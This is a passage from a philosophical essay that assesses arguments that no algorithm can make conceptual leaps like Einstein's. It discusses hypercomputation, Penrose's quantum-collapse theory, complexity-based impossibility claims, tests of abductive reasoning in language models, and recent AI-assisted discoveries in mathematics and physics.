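Small errors can also grow. Pitowsky discussed a particle bouncing between mirrors so that any error about its starting position doubles with each round. To predict its position to within half the width of its box after 30 rounds, one must know the starting position to about one part in two billion. If brains are like this, a simulation of Einstein's brain would soon diverge from the real one. But a draught from an open window would also have changed the details of his brain, and presumably it wouldn't have made him a worse physicist. The simulation only has to match his ability in physics, not his day-to-day thoughts.

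### A computer beside a black hole

The most serious proposals for super-Turing machines come from Einstein's theory of relativity. Clocks in different places can run at different rates, and the equations allow spacetimes in which one traveller's endless future lies within another's finite past. In a 1987 lecture, Pitowsky imagined a mathematician who wanted to know whether Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, was true. The mathematician travels in a satellite while his students, and then their students, check one case after another for ever.

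István Németi proposed a similar arrangement at about the same time, and he and his colleagues later worked out a version using a huge, slowly rotating black hole. In principle, this setup could solve the halting problem much as the accelerating Turing machine does. A partner computer has endless time to run a program and signals the observer if the program halts. If no signal has arrived after an hour on the observer's clock, the program never halts.

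Physicists have raised several difficulties. The signal might arrive with so much energy that it destroys the observer. A partner that computes forever may also need unlimited memory, and so unlimited matter. Németi's group has offered solutions, and the debate continues. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* counts proposals like this among the sensible ones.

If such a machine were possible, the physical thesis would be false, but this would barely help the defender, because nothing like it was going on in Einstein's head. The defender needs an uncomputable process in the brain to rescue the impossibility premise. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of their three theses is true. The critic who makes the strong objection therefore has respectable evidence for its second step but no proof, and a defender who wants to overturn that step has to explain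 why brains would be an exception.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on Einstein. They think general intelligence requires the ability to find new uses for things. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers or crack coconuts. They argue that nobody can list all its uses in advance and that none follows logically from the others. An algorithm, they say, can only draw conclusions from the categories and rules it started with, so it can't find a use that wasn't already implicit in them. Animals find new uses all the time, so they conclude that "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable".

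This argument's starting point isn't circular, because anyone can consider whether a complete list of uses exists without having an opinion about the brain. But an algorithm doesn't need a list of the things it will find. The adding machine produces sums from six rules, without a list of sums. A program could store the shapes, weights and hardness of objects and simulate each one striking a coconut. It would find that the corner of the engine block can crack the coconut, even if nobody had ever mentioned engines and coconuts together.

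Roli and his co-authors could reply that this use was implicit in the shapes and the laws of motion. That is true, but it was also implicit in the physical world of a chimpanzee that discovers the same use, and perhaps in the chimpanzee's brain. They would have to say that the chimpanzee's discovery was not implicit in anything a computer could reproduce. That assumes the chimpanzee is not computable, which makes the argument circular again.

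They also consider a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. The robot might eventually crack one by moving at random. They object that it couldn't identify "hard and sharp" in advance as the property to look for, or detect whether it was getting closer, so its success would be "blind luck over some unknown time scale". That may be true, but the robot would still have opened the coconut by running an algorithm, so the objection is about how long the search would take.

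*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also claims that a program's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, while an animal's actions depend partly on its internal history. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that language models have plenty of internal history in their weights and in the text they have already processed.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, go further and attack the physical thesis directly. They say that being able to simulate a process doesn't make the process a computation. This is right, but AGI depends on what a system can do, and a simulated mathematician's proof is a real proof. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that before a creature can apply any rules, it has to work out which of countless features of its surroundings are relevant, and that no algorithm can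 fully capture how it does this.

They add that their account needs no new forces or laws of physics, which makes it harder to see what could be uncomputable. If the known laws govern every molecule in a cell, and a computer can simulate those laws, then it can simulate the cell. Jaeger and colleagues stress that the history of life is full of accidents that the laws allow but don't determine. Such accidents make a history unpredictable, but a simulation can include them too.

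Both papers draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen or on related ideas about organisms that make and repair themselves. Rosen argued mathematically that such a system has no largest model. Roli and colleagues take this to mean that every formal model leaves out some of what an organism can do, although they accept that one can always extend the model to cover any particular behaviour. The same is true of Post's machines, and it doesn't follow that either they or the organism outdo every program. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) endorses the claim that self-producing systems are uncomputable, but admits that this is difficult to prove from the theory of such systems alone. *Closing the Loop* (2024) describes its own model of self-manufacturing cells as hypercomputational, and cites Davis's point that uncomputable inputs can produce uncomputable outputs. Someone would still have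 to show that real cells receive uncomputable inputs.

### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that engineering human-level intelligence requires emulating the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system. What it does next depends on a long history, not just on the last step or two, and can't be worked out from averages over time. They think no mathematics can predict such systems accurately enough, and they count turbulence in fluids among the simplest examples.

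This argument isn't circular, but it has a weakness in the word "can't". William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, separates an "epistemic cannot" (we know of no mathematical method) from a "logical cannot" (there could be no such method). Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second and compare their result to the unsolvability of the halting problem, but they offer no comparable proof. When they consider whether someone might invent new mathematics, they cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

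They come closest to a proof when they say that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. This is the problem of growing errors again, and it means that nobody could use a simulation to predict what a particular person will do next year. But a simulated storm that departs from the real one after a week still behaves like a storm. As Rapaport says, an AGI only has to fall within the range of human ability, and it needn't copy a particular person. People also manage with incomplete models of the world, though they make mistakes such as crashing cars and failing to understand puns.

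One of their predictions already looks wrong. They wrote that it is impossible even to begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. According to *In Our Own Image* (2024), the book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Rapaport conceded in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, but denied that it understands what it says.

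Even if nobody could ever build the model, that would only show a limit on what engineers can do. A Turing machine that reproduces a brain's behaviour might still exist in the mathematical sense without anyone being able to find it.

### Penrose's physics

Roger Penrose is the best-known defender of the view that the brain uses uncomputable physics. He concluded from the Gödel argument that human understanding is not computable, so he looked for a place in physics where something uncomputable might happen. He settled on a gap in quantum mechanics. The theory allows an object to be in a superposition of two positions, but anyone who measures its position finds it in just one. Physicists disagree about how, or whether, the superposition "collapses".

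Penrose proposed that gravity causes the collapse. A mass in two positions would curve spacetime in two different ways at once, and he argued that this situation is unstable. Its expected lifetime is

τ = ħ / E

where ħ is a constant of quantum theory and *E* is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements. Doubling *E* halves the lifetime, so large objects collapse almost at once while single particles can remain in superposition for a very long time.

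Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff then suggested that these collapses take place in microtubules, tiny tubes of the protein tubulin inside nerve cells, and that each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. According to Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a collapse after 25 thousandths of a second would require about 20 billion tubulin molecules to be in superposition together. In a later version of the theory, they write, collapses happen after a ten-millionth of a second, which requires about 10¹⁵ of the brain's roughly 10¹⁹ tubulins.

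Physicists have tested one version of the collapse. Lajos Diósi reached the same formula independently and added a detailed law of motion, under which charged particles should constantly give off faint radiation. The amount of radiation depends on the assumed spread of each atomic nucleus's mass. Penrose's approach gives a spread of about 5 trillionths of a metre for germanium. In 2021 an experiment with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy found too little radiation for this value, so the spread would have to be at least eleven times as large. Results from the XENONnT detector have since raised the minimum to about ninety times Penrose's value.

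Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi, explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) that the experiment excluded Diósi's law only when combined with Penrose's value for the spread. Penrose's own formula predicts no radiation, and nobody has tested it. A direct test might require putting a small mirror into a superposition and measuring how long the superposition lasts. According to *Wavefunction Collapse in String Theory* (2026), the spreads still allowed in Diósi's version tend to make collapse too slow to explain why large objects have definite positions.

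The evidence about microtubules is also incomplete. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds in warm, wet tissue, a million times too short even for the later version of the theory. The theory's supporters dispute his figures. Laboratory studies of isolated microtubules have found light-induced states that last about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Some researchers interpret these states as quantum, and anaesthetics weaken some of these effects. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* reports the result stated in its title, which the theory predicts. Wiest (2025) argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that findings like these make a quantum basis for consciousness plausible.

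The rat experiment suggests that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but that action could be ordinary chemistry. Ma and Wang note that most of the evidence for quantum effects comes from outside the intact brain. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* says that no experiment has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living animal.

Even complete success in these experiments wouldn't show that the brain is super-Turing, because ordinary quantum effects are computable. The defender needs collapses whose outcomes follow an uncomputable rule, and a brain that can use those outcomes. Penrose has given no law for how a collapse unfolds, so there is no particular uncomputable function to look for.

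Penrose avoids the circularity of the bare argument from Einstein because he starts from Gödel's theorem. But his physics doesn't strengthen his case that minds are uncomputable. He proposed that wave-function collapse is uncomputable because he had already concluded that minds are, so citing the proposal as evidence for that conclusion is circular. This would change if physicists identified an uncomputable process from evidence unrelated to the mind.

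### Who has to prove what?

Each side has to give reasons for what it asserts. Schlereth has to support the impossibility premise, and a critic who makes the strong objection has to defend the physical thesis. A critic who makes the modest objection only has to examine Schlereth's reasons.

Davis puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that nature goes beyond what Turing machines can compute. This seems a fair rule for weighing evidence, since the computable view has a long record of success and no one has confirmed a counterexample. Dresner (2008) remarks that counterexamples to the physical thesis are not easy to give, even though many philosophers think it is at best contingently true. But the rule doesn't settle what is true. If physicists had never looked inside brains, the lack of counterexamples there would be very weak evidence that brains are computable.

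If neither side has proved its case, the argument from Einstein fails as a proof, because we have no sufficient reason to accept one of its premises. That doesn't show that algorithmic AGI is possible, or that the chances are even, just as a failed prosecution doesn't show that the defendant has a fifty per cent chance of being guilty. Someone impressed by the record of computational physics can reasonably think the mind is very likely computable, while admitting that this is a judgement about the evidence so far.

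A defender could retreat to the claim that nobody has proved that an algorithm can do what Einstein did. The modest objection doesn't refute that claim, which is much weaker than "AGI is mathematically impossible".

### Artificial minds that are not algorithmic

If the defender is right and the brain uses an uncomputable physical process, engineers might be able to use it too. For example, if collapses in microtubules turned out to produce new ideas, someone could try to grow microtubules outside the body or find another material in which the same collapses occur. The resulting device would be artificial and might match people at everything they do, but it would not be a Turing machine.

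The argument from Einstein allows for this, since it concludes only that no AGI is purely algorithmic. It would rule out AGI altogether only if AGI were defined as an algorithmic system, as some authors define it. Roli and colleagues explicitly restrict their claim that AGI is impossible to the current algorithmic framework, and they suggest that researchers might get around the limit by building robots out of living cells. This prospect interests them but also worries them, because they think a machine that could choose its own goals might escape human control.

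The defender could block this route by holding, as Gödel did, that the uncomputable part of the mind is not physical, which would leave engineers nothing to copy. Or the process might be physical but work only in a whole living body, so reproducing it would require making something very like an animal. Otherwise, discovering uncomputable physics in the brain would be a problem mainly for people trying to build AGI on digital computers, who would need a different kind of hardware.

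## Does a weaker version hold, about present AI or feasible search?

Even if human thought is computable, Einstein's discoveries might show that today's AI can't make conceptual leaps, or that no computer could make one in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy (2026) draws similar distinctions among doubts about AI systems. A task may be uncomputable, computable but only far too slowly, or fast enough to compute but impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. Schlereth says leaps are uncomputable, whereas the weaker claims are about time, data and existing programs.

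Algorithms that reach the same result can differ enormously in how long they take. Einstein's formula for a moving observer's time fits into 232 binary digits, so a machine could print it by working through all of the roughly 7 × 10⁶⁹ strings of that length. At a billion billion strings a second, the search would take about 2 × 10⁴⁴ years, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Ignatowsky's method is also algorithmic, but it is practical because his assumptions about symmetry reduce the same problem to measuring one number.

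### Zahavy's case against language models

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published *LLMs can't jump* in January 2026, and the machine learning conference ICML later listed it as *Position: LLMs can't jump*. Large language models (LLMs), which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, are neural networks trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text.

Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A line jumps from sense experience up to a set of axioms, and deductions then lead back down to statements that people can check against experience. To say what kind of reasoning the jump is, Zahavy uses a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which a bag of beans illustrates:

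| Reasoning | What we know | What we conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans came from it | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans came from this bag, and they are white | All the beans in this bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans came from this bag |

Of deduction, induction and abduction, only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction proposes an explanation, and Zahavy also uses the word for inventing a new rule that explains something surprising. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He says a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, but could not have come up with those assumptions itself.

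The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy accepts that language models can perform abduction when it means choosing among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent an explanation for which no words exist yet.

One of his reasons is that Einstein had almost no error to correct. Neural networks learn by reducing the errors in their predictions. Before general relativity, Newton's law of gravity agreed with nearly every observation. Experiments had shown that a body's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program designed only to reduce its errors would not have needed a new theory of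 space and time, and might well have proposed Vulcan too.

This is a good argument against relying on prediction errors alone. But Einstein also had a contradiction to work on. Gravity acts instantly across any distance in Newton's theory, but observers in special relativity disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant, so the two theories conflict. Zahavy accepts that an AI searching the scientific literature for inconsistencies could plausibly find a conflict like this. He adds, correctly, that finding a fault is different from fixing it, but a program can score proposed repairs for consistency as well as accuracy.

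Zahavy also considers programs that look for the shortest description of their data. Suppose a table lists the inertial mass and the gravitational mass of 1,000 bodies. A program that notices the two columns are identical can drop one and save 1,000 numbers. Physicists had already done this by stating that the two masses are equal. Einstein wanted to know why they are equal, and answering that question doesn't shorten the table any further. Zahavy points out that introducing curved geometry makes a theory of gravity more complicated before making it simpler, so a program that always took the shorter description might never reach Einstein's theory.

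A program could get past this obstacle by keeping a promising theory for a while even when the theory is doing badly. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) lists the abilities AI needs for such breakthroughs, including holding on to risky hypotheses long enough to test them. People often do this through stubborn belief. The Ruffian, a newsletter that discusses Zahavy's paper, suggests that great scientists' deep convictions work "like search heuristics". Faraday's Christian faith led him to expect unity among the forces of nature, and Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole. If that is how convictions help, a programmer could give a machine something similar, such as a strong preference for theories that treat two forces as one.

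Zahavy's other reason is that language models have only descriptions of physical sensations. He thinks Einstein reached the equivalence of gravity and acceleration by imagining such sensations, for example falling off a roof and feeling no weight. It isn't clear, though, that the sensation itself led him to the idea. Nobody in 1907 had felt acceleration through empty space in a closed box. Einstein needed to know how objects would move in the box, and a model can learn a good deal about that from text.

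Zahavy's remedy is better world models, which are programs that predict how a scene will change when someone acts in it. A video generator can show an apple falling because apples usually fall in videos. A world model such as Google DeepMind's Genie also lets its user take actions, so a future version might let someone cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens inside. Zahavy hopes this will turn the leap "from a mystical insight into a reproducible algorithmic process". World models run on digital computers, so if he is right, the impossibility premise is false. Zahavy disagrees with Schlereth about what algorithms can do, although his title may sound like support.

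### Tests of abduction

Researchers have begun to measure how well language models explain things. Elenchos, a test by Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, gives a model a formal system and a second version whose rules may have changed. The model has to say whether they have changed, and how. One of the systems is the lambda calculus, a tiny language for defining functions, but ordinary multiplication shows the idea. Suppose a strange calculator gives these answers:

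| Sum | Calculator's answer | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 × 5 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 × 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 × 3 | 22 | 21 |

If a calculator adds 1 whenever both numbers are odd, it is easy to see that something is wrong, but it takes a little more thought to suggest that rule. Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often noticed a change but had trouble identifying it. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. Giving the models more time to reason helped only modestly, though that result is preliminary.

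Another test uses syllogisms. From "all whales are mammals" and "Moby is a whale", one can deduce that Moby is a mammal. In abduction, one might instead guess that Moby is a whale from knowing that all whales are mammals and that Moby is a mammal. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models such as GPT and Llama generally did worse at abduction than at deduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey that also compares open and closed models on standard tests, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage".

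These results support Zahavy's view that abduction is a weak point of language models, but not that it is a weak point of algorithms in general. A short program could solve the calculator puzzle by checking each of a list of possible changes against the answers. The puzzles are much easier than Einstein's problem in one respect, because whoever set them knew there was a hidden rule to find.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that a language model's explanations only look like abduction, because the model is continuing a text in a likely way. They allow that models seem to perform at least "weak abduction", producing plausible hypotheses without strong commitment to them. On this view, the models don't check those hypotheses against reality unless another system helps. But an AGI could consist of several programs, with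 a language model proposing ideas and other programs testing them. Scientists also rely on laboratories, colleagues and referees to catch their mistakes.

### Would the search take too long?

The best-known argument based on computational resources comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They consider it useful for cognitive science to describe human thought as computation, but they claim that engineers can't feasibly recreate it. In the abstract, they claim a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

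The proof is about learning from examples. An engineer might have a huge collection of records, each describing a situation and what a person did in it, and want a program that behaves similarly in new situations. According to Neerlandistiek's (2024) summary of the theorem, learning even an approximate model of human cognition from such data is NP-hard without further assumptions about the kind of model.

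A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists think no such methods exist. One NP-hard problem is deciding whether some selection from a list of weights adds up exactly to a given total. With 60 weights, there are about a billion billion possible selections.

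However, NP-hardness concerns a problem in general, and many particular cases are easy. Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the total is 37. We can repeatedly take the largest weight that still fits, which gives 32, then 4, then 1. This works because each weight is greater than all the smaller ones put together, and anyone who knows this can solve the case in seconds.

Human behaviour might also be a case with helpful structure. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about how the pairs of situations and behaviours are distributed. He says a repair would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of a learning system's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to find some kinds of solution before others. In the weights example, a program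 that always tried the largest weight first would have a very useful bias. Another possible repair is to prove the theorem for a subset of the data, but that subset would also have to be defined.

Evolution and childhood also raise problems for the argument. If producing human-level cognition were infeasible for every process, there would be no humans. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, because evolution doesn't learn a program from records of behaviour. That is fair, but engineers don't have to rely only on such records either. They can let programs compete or act in simulated worlds, and check the results. Children do learn from the behaviour of people around them, and within a few years, presumably because their brains have evolved helpful biases. It is unclear why engineers couldn't find some too.

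One version of the argument about computing resources would separate brains from ordinary computers without claiming that brains can compute things a Turing machine can't. If brains were quantum computers, a Turing machine could still simulate them, but perhaps only exponentially more slowly. Human thought would then be computable, but the machines we have would be too slow to reproduce it in practice. No experiment has shown that brains work this way, and if they did, engineers could try building AGI on quantum computers.

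The claim that no feasible algorithm can make leaps like Einstein's is open to the same charge of circularity as the original argument, unless it has an independent proof. If human thought is an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, then a feasible algorithm has already made those leaps. The claim that present AI can't make them avoids the charge because we can test it by experiment.

### Models that have never heard of relativity

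Asking a modern chatbot to invent relativity would prove nothing, since the answer appears many times in its training data. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, reduces this problem by turning landmark discoveries into puzzles without their usual technical terms and having models reconstruct the solutions. But a model may still recognise a familiar idea in plain words, and whoever writes the puzzle has already decided what the problem is.

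Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a stricter test. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said an AI that could do this would be AGI. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes his definition of AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can".

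Elon Musk objected that this sets the bar too high. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he thinks a machine capable of it would be superintelligent, because Einstein was so exceptional. The argument's third premise has the same difficulty, since failing the test wouldn't show that a machine falls short of ordinary human ability. Passing it would still refute the claim that no algorithm can make a leap.

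The cutoff date also matters, because Einstein proposed the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and a model with a 1911 cutoff could have been trained on it. That model would start where Einstein's documented search started. A test of whether a model can reach the equivalence idea itself, which Zahavy considers the real jump, would need a cutoff of 1906 or earlier, and a test on special relativity would need one before June 1905.

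Several groups have trained language models only on old text, and some of the cutoffs are early enough. This table combines figures from *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) with its makers' description of *GPT-1905*. A parameter is an adjustable number in a model, such as a weight.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Could it have read about relativity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | No |
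| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 | No |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | No |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | 1905 | No |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | Special relativity only |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | Both theories |

GPT-1905 learned from about 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in books and newspapers. It learned about Lorentz's electron theory and Planck's early work, but not about special relativity. But all its training text is in English, and Einstein, Lorentz, Planck and Poincaré mostly published in other languages, so the text may include less of the relevant physics than Einstein had read.

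Researchers also have to make sure that the training data contains no text from after the cutoff. A scanned book from 1890 might include a preface from 1950. They can check by measuring how well a model predicts text from before and after its cutoff. GPT-1900 is clearly worse at predicting later text, which takes 2.038 bits per byte to encode, about 40 percent more than the 1.455 bits for earlier text. But these figures are averages, so a single page about Einstein in the training data could easily go undetected.

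In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model practised explaining observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, black-body radiation and radioactive decay. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and its makers recommend a later version as the best. The experiment is closer to Einstein's situation than a syllogism is, but the model was given the contradictory observations, while physicists in 1900 had to work out which of many oddities mattered. The rewards may also steer the model towards modern physics if the person designing them knows it.

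The largest obstacle is that the historical models are weak. Talkie, the biggest in the table, was trained on 260 billion tokens, and *Introducing talkie* says its makers were planning a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Modern systems train on trillions of tokens, and there may not be enough surviving text from before 1905 to train a comparable one in the same way. If a small model fails to find relativity, as most people would, we can't tell whether it lacked a special power to make leaps or was just bad at physics.

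### Has AI formed new concepts in 2026?

Results from the strongest models are better evidence of what AI can do, although those models were trained on modern science. In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues divided discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. Their examples of AI discoveries included protein structures in the first category and a formula for the concentration of dark matter in the second. They put calculus and general relativity in the third category, and entered only a question mark there for AI.

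They don't think this gap is permanent. In their view, much of the most visible recent work has gone into systems that predict well without offering a theory, such as weather models, because people chose to build them. They want researchers to build AI that looks for principles and asks its own questions.

The most dramatic results since then have been in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, with many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that the quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had "toyed with" but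 had not put together (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). That sounds like an exceptional combination of existing ideas.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Keating considers vastly more important.

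In March the mathematician Terence Tao had said he was fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. If he was right, the proof contains at least one of these. A new connection might not satisfy a defender of the impossibility premise, but a new type of mathematics would be hard to distinguish from a conceptual leap. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques.

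It may take a long time to find out. Claude also wrote an explanation in ordinary language, but it is more than 250,000 pages long and Alpöge decided not to release it. Mathematicians could instead look at the definitions in the Lean code. A definition that appears in no earlier work and shortens thousands of later steps would be a candidate for a new concept, like the invented term for "parent" in the family tree. They will also be able to compare the proof with a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo produced without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

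Even if the proof contains a new concept, someone has to establish who formed it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the general approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one of these, Claude's suggestion for how long to make a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Choosing a length is a technical decision, but making a crucial one may take a good deal of understanding.

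Claude's earlier work on the same function was more clearly a large-scale search. In August it proved that at least 67.2 percent of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann thought they all do. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of Claude check its attempts. Anthropic described the result as extending mathematicians' existing ideas. Maynard said at the time that there was "no pathway" from any of those approaches to the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof of the hypothesis came three months later. He may have been right about those approaches, but anyone who had concluded that AI was nowhere near a proof would have been wrong.

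A mathematical breakthrough may not carry over to physics. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, stresses that a consistent theory can describe a universe other than ours. Only observation can show which theory is right, and this can take years. But the same is true of theories that people invent. Einstein had already made his leap when astronomers tested his prediction about starlight in 1919, and he would have made it even if they had not confirmed the prediction.

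Physics may already have an example. On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity in empty space, which he developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using about 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the theory gives finite answers where calculations normally give infinite ones, and it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Until physicists have examined the theory and established which ideas came from the model, it can't count as evidence for either side.

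Failures at invention can be hard to interpret too. Suppose a model tried to invent a new way of training AI and did much worse than human researchers. A better training method need not involve a new concept, so the failure might show only that the model was weak at research in general.

Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, explains why outsiders struggle to judge claims that AI has made a discovery. Companies don't let others search their training data, so nobody can be sure that an idea is new. They often don't publish the conversations between researchers and the model, which would show where an idea came from, and they may not report failed attempts. The checks on the Riemann proof show that it is correct, but not how it was produced.

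### What a success or a failure would show

The impossibility premise is about every algorithm, so one clear counterexample would refute it, such as a model with a 1904 cutoff that worked out special relativity without being given the answer. A defender couldn't rescue the premise by saying that the model had learned from text written by people. That text is finite, so one could build it into the program, and the combination would still be a Turing machine. The text also wouldn't contain special relativity, since nobody had thought of it yet.

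Such a success would refute the main premise of the argument against algorithmic AGI. It would not settle whether human minds are computable, because the machine might have reached relativity by a different route from Einstein's.

A failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks the impossibility premise is as likely to be true as false. She also thinks that today's models have a 95 percent chance of failing a particular test even if algorithms can make leaps. When they fail, her confidence in the premise should rise from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If she had put that chance of failure at 20 percent, her confidence would rise to about 83 percent. So failures could become substantial evidence if future systems matched the best scientists at everything except forming new concepts, and kept failing at that under fair conditions. At present we have no good reason to expect a model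 like GPT-1905 to succeed, even if leaps are entirely algorithmic.

People may also redefine "leap" after each success. Many researchers assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require new theories. If the proof turns out to use only existing tools, they may reasonably conclude that the problem needed less conceptual novelty than they had thought. But if someone decides that the proof can't contain a new concept because a machine helped find it, no result could count against the impossibility premise.

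If using known ideas disqualifies a machine's discovery, it also disqualifies relativity. Lorentz had already written down the formula for local time, and the mathematics of curved space that Grossmann showed Einstein goes back to Riemann. A defender can reply that Einstein gave the formula a new meaning and asked a question others had not asked, whereas Claude and Alpöge were answering a question of Riemann's. That distinction is sensible, provided the defender still applies it when a machine asks a new question.

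Hassabis's test has an advantage here because he described it in advance. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. NewsNowGR calls this an enormous milestone but says it doesn't pass the Einstein test. Hassabis had asked for a new theory of physics months earlier, and the Navier–Stokes equations date from the nineteenth century, so this verdict doesn't raise the standard after the fact.
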